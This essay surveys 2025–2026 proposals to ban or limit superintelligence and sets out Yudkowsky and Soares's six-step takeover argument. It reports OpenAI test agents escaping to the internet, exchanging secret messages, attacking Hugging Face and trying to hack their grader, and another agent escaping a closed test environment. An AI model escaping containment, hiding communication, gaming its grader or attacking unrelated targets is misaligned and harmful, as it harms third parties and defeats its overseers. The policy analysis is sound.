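On October 22, 2025, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published the *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence at least until most scientists agree that people can develop it "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports doing so. An accompanying note describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", which is close to the usual definition.

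The first signatories were unusually varied. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, and five Nobel laureates. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reports that Prince Harry also signed. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* soon reported over 50,000 signatures, and the Future of Life Institute now lists 134,015.

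The prohibition is conditional, so people who hope for superintelligence can support it if they want safety first. But the Statement includes no test for when scientists have reached a consensus or the public has agreed. It might also be impossible to show that a superintelligence is safe without building one, in which case the ban would never end. Researchers could still study weaker systems, but this would help only if their findings also held for a superintelligence. The best-known argument for a ban includes the claim that no one could count on that.

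### The argument from danger

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute make that argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In outline:

1. People can build a superintelligence, and companies are trying to.
2. Developers do not write a modern AI system's goals into it. They adjust billions of numbers until its behavior scores well, and nobody can reliably read its goals from the numbers.
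3. A system trained this way will probably end up wanting something its developers did not intend. Evolution "trained" people to pass on their genes, for example, but people invented contraception.
4. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more energy and materials, and without people who might interfere. A superintelligence with the wrong goals would therefore have a reason to take what people need to live.
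5. It would succeed, because it would be better than people at planning, invention and persuasion.
6. People could not learn from the mistake, because nobody would survive it.

Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like today's methods, everyone will die. Their argument does not require the machine to be conscious or to hate anyone. They want governments to jointly stop AI development. If Landgrebe and Smith were right that AGI is impossible, no one could build a superintelligence and there would be nothing to ban.

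An incident in July 2026 gives the third premise some support. During a test of hacking skills, more than 1,000 OpenAI agents found a way onto the internet, exchanged secret messages and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, notes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) that nobody had asked the agents to attack their targets, which were unrelated to their task, and that they also tried to hack the program that graded them. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, says that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach. The incident shows that AI agents can pursue aims their developers never intended, but it doesn't show that future developers will be unable to prevent this.

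Amodei thinks developers can prevent a disaster. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026), he argues that the risk depends on how carefully people build AI, and rejects the comparison to rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He considers today's models a "gold mine of insight" into what can go wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that developers can practice only on systems too weak to defeat them, and that methods that work on those systems may fail on the first one strong enough to do so. Researchers cannot fully test whether the methods would work on such a system without risking disaster.

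*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) uses the book's argument to test a method for checking whether decision-makers understand the case for a decision. Barrett and colleagues chose the argument because it combines great uncertainty with very high stakes. They write that theoretical arguments may have to replace measurements where nobody can measure a system directly. They add that knowing we can't understand a very advanced AI may itself be useful.

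People can doubt the book's conclusion and still want a ban. Someone who gave each of the six premises an 80% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones were true, would put the chance that all six are true at about 26% (0.8<sup>6</sup>).

### Proposals from late 2026

On September 23, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence permanently in the United States. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar), defines it as AI that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The ban also covers any system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Work on other advanced AI would pause until a new federal agency had set safety rules. Offenders could get up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face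 the "corporate death penalty", which usually means the government dissolves them.

The word "match" extends the ban to AGI. It might also cover systems already on sale, since the best models outscore people on a test of easy questions and have helped prove theorems that people could not prove alone. Earlier that month, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders had described the target as systems that "surpass human intelligence", a much higher threshold.

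*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress, but reported that several employees of leading AI companies supported it. One of them, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, thought the current path would most likely end in "an existential catastrophe for humanity". The issue also divides people along unusual lines. Sanders and Bannon have joined forces against data centers, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

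On November 30, OpenAI also called for limits in *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its own future. They proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how smart AI may become relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved, and developers would have to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each threshold.

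Their reasoning differs from Yudkowsky and Soares's. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes their warning that even a "perfectly aligned AI", one with exactly the goals people intended, might be beyond our control if it were vastly beyond our understanding.

To measure progress, OpenAI suggests a score called perplexity, which its chief scientist had proposed a week earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki 2026). It measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the *N* words of a text the probabilities *p*<sub>1</sub> to *p<sub>N</sub>*, its perplexity is

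(1 / (*p*<sub>1</sub> × *p*<sub>2</sub> × … × *p<sub>N</sub>*))<sup>1/*N*</sup>.

A model that gave every correct word a probability of one in four would score 4, as if it were always choosing among four equally likely words. Lower scores are better.

Perplexity can rank models on the same test, but it is a poor measure of how far they exceed people. In 2022 Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that even fairly small language models predicted the next word better than people, though the models were far worse than people at most other tasks. Perplexity also leaves out much of what a model learns later, when developers train it to solve problems and use tools.

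Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that OpenAI proposed no initial limit, inspector or penalty. In *People must remain in control of the future*, the commentator Stephen Downes (2026) calls the plan a fancy way of saying there are no limits. This criticism is fair to the proposal as it stands, though a limit that can rise later may still stop a company now. By OpenAI's account, an agent escaped from a closed test environment in September, and the company temporarily halted the training and testing of its strongest models in response.

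Amodei would limit how fast AI advances. In his September essay, he wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". His November outline for a law has five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, independent evaluators working inside companies, speed limits to keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a slower pace at the frontier. He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely.

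A speed limit delays every level of capability without forbidding any. A 64-fold increase in some measure of capability takes two years if the measure doubles every four months, and six years if it doubles once a year. Amodei's plan therefore depends on using the extra time well. Safety experts warned that his law would still allow dangerous progress, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, welcomes the warning about commercial pressure but objects to letting Amodei set the pace, because Anthropic is currently winning the race.

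At the United Nations in late September, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement: World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, reported that Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing" and that President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. Altman and Amodei briefed the Security Council and asked for common testing standards. Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, wanted governments to go further by licensing AI systems and halting work on AI that improves itself. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urged governments not to wait for another warning shot.

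| Proposal | What it would forbid or limit | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| *Statement on Superintelligence* | AI that significantly outperforms everyone at essentially all cognitive tasks | Until scientists agree it will be safe and the public supports it |
| Sanders and Casar | AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks, or could disempower humanity | Permanently |
| OpenAI | AI that exceeds people by more than an agreed amount | Until safeguards or human abilities improve |
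| Amodei | Progress too fast for safety work to keep up | As long as the law applies, with no upper limit on capability |
| Declaration by 22 countries | AI outside human control | No end date |

### Drawing the line

All these definitions are hard to enforce, because inspectors can test whether a system outperforms people only after someone has built it, and by then it may be too late. A practical ban would need a limit that inspectors could check beforehand, such as a cap on the number of chips a developer may use.

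Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that nobody should have more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. Each could perform about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, so eight could do about 2.5 × 10<sup>23</sup> in a year. OpenAI's GPT-4, which came out in 2023, took an estimated 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train. Eight chips running at full speed would need about 80 years to perform that many.

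The limit would not stay strict for long. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that better methods were reducing the computation needed for a given level of performance almost threefold a year. After four years of threefold reductions, eight chips could train an equivalent of GPT-4 in about a year. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore also want to ban research into more efficient methods. Such a ban would be much harder to police, because this research can look like ordinary computer science and may need only a few people.

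A limit strict enough to prevent superintelligence might also stop a lot of harmless AI, along with the new medicines and other benefits it could have provided. Townhall's *It Wouldn’t Be Intelligent to Ban AI Superintelligence* (2026) calls for regulation and better security instead of a ban. But regulators would also have to decide which systems were too dangerous to allow.

### If superintelligence is infeasible

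The computer scientist Cal Newport doubts that today's AI companies can build superintelligence. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026), he writes that nobody knows whether it is possible, and that if it is, it is still many key innovations away. He dismisses the idea that AI will design its own successors as a "trope" that goes back to Good's 1965 paper. But the age of an idea is not evidence against it, and AI already does a growing share of AI research.

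Newport's second claim, which does not depend on the first, is that people who believe they are racing to build the most powerful technology ever will care less about the damage they do. He blames the Hugging Face attack on this attitude, and compares OpenAI's test to putting a fleet of experimental self-driving cars on a highway and hoping one avoids crashing long enough to win a navigation contest.

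If he is right on both points, a ban on superintelligence would forbid something nobody could do, as the English Parliament did in 1404 when it made it a felony to multiply gold or silver by alchemy. Alchemists' failed attempts could still poison them with mercury or waste their patrons' money. Likewise, a law against reckless AI experiments could prevent harm even if superintelligence is impossible, and it would not need to define superintelligence. Newport wants this kind of intervention. He does not want to end AI research, and points out that many successful AI systems have little to do with language models.

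A ban on superintelligence itself can make sense even if it is unlikely that anyone could build it. Suppose superintelligence has a 10% chance of being feasible this century and, if built, a 20% chance of killing everyone, and that a ban would halve the chance that anyone builds it. The ban would then lower the risk of extinction by up to one percentage point, equivalent to saving about 80 million of the people now alive. Doubts about feasibility reduce the expected harms and benefits of superintelligence in the same proportion, so they don't by themselves change which is larger. But they do make a ban's other drawbacks, such as inspections and the loss of weaker AI, harder to justify.

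### Rivals who continue

Amodei's first reason for opposing a pause is that authoritarian states must not get powerful AI first. Whether this is a good reason depends on how likely the winner is to keep control of the AI.

Suppose two countries must each decide whether to stop or continue. Winning the race is worth 10 to a country, losing it costs 10, and a catastrophe costs each of them 100. If both stop, both get zero. If *p* is the chance that a superintelligence causes a catastrophe, a country that continues alone can expect

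10 × (1 − *p*) − 100 × *p*,

which is positive only if *p* is below about 9%. Above that, each country does better by stopping as long as the other one stops. But if the other continues, stopping means certain defeat without removing the danger, so it is better to continue too. (This assumes that a second competitor does not add to the risk. If racing makes both countries careless, continuing is less attractive.)

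Two governments that both believed Yudkowsky and Soares would therefore want a ban, but each would need to know that the other was keeping to it. Large data centers use so much power that they are hard to hide, which makes compliance easier to check. A government that thought the risk was only 1% would want to continue even if it fully trusted its rival. Amodei favors talks with China alongside limits on chip exports, and his November essay welcomed a new US-China hotline for reporting AI incidents.

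### Would someone build it anyway?

People often say that if superintelligence can be built, someone will build it. In 2023, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* gave two reasons for trying to build it. The company expected superintelligence to lead to a much better world, and thought preventing its creation would be risky and difficult. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* (2026) reported in November that Meta's chief executive had announced, "Superintelligence Is Arriving".

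In *The Politics of Superintelligence* (Noema, 2025), James O'Sullivan of University College Cork argues that once people accept superintelligence as inevitable, they stop asking whether anyone should build it and leave its future to a small group of technologists. The prediction can also help to fulfill itself, because a company that is sure its rivals will build superintelligence has a reason to build it first. O'Sullivan's argument gives people reason to be suspicious of the claim of inevitability, but a claim can serve the interests of its proponents and still be true. The incentives Chalmers describes are a better reason to take it seriously, since companies and armies have a lot to gain from more capable AI.

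In his 2014 book, Bostrom gave a more careful version called the technological completion conjecture. It holds that if scientific and technological development does not effectively stop, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. The conjecture is weaker than it sounds because it sets no date, so a ban could last for centuries without refuting it. It also assumes that development continues, and a ban is an attempt to stop development in one area. Bostrom concluded that people should try to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up the ones that protect against them.

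Human reproductive cloning seems to be a counterexample to the popular version. In 1996 researchers in Scotland created Dolly the sheep by replacing an egg's nucleus with one from an adult sheep's cell. Researchers in Oregon used the same technique to make human embryos in 2013, and a team in Shanghai announced two cloned monkeys in 2018. Cloning a baby is therefore probably feasible, yet there has been no confirmed birth in the 30 years since Dolly. Dozens of countries ban human reproductive cloning, but the United States has no federal law against it, so people's reluctance has probably mattered too.

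People have held back from cloning humans, which they could probably do, but superintelligence would be much harder to resist. Few people want a clone, and couples who cannot conceive usually have other options. A country with cloned citizens would gain no advantage over its neighbors, so there has never been a cloning race. Early attempts would also be likely to harm mothers and babies. Dolly the sheep was the only lamb born from 277 reconstructed eggs. By contrast, AI companies can sell each improvement on the way to superintelligence, and most of their products do not hurt anyone.

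Cloning also has a clear line that scientists can avoid crossing by accident. They can make cloned embryos for research and still obey a law against implanting them in a womb. By contrast, training an AI model to program better may also bring it closer to superintelligence, and developers often discover what a model can do only after training it.

A ban on superintelligence would be easier to enforce than a ban on human cloning, at least for now, because training the largest AI models takes enormous data centers, which are harder to hide than cloning attempts at a fertility clinic. But it would have to be far more reliable. A cloning ban that was sometimes broken would still prevent most cloned births, whereas a single violation of a superintelligence ban could kill everyone if Yudkowsky and Soares are right. If 20 countries and companies each had an independent 5% chance of breaking the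 ban over the next few decades, the chance that none of them did would be 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 36%.
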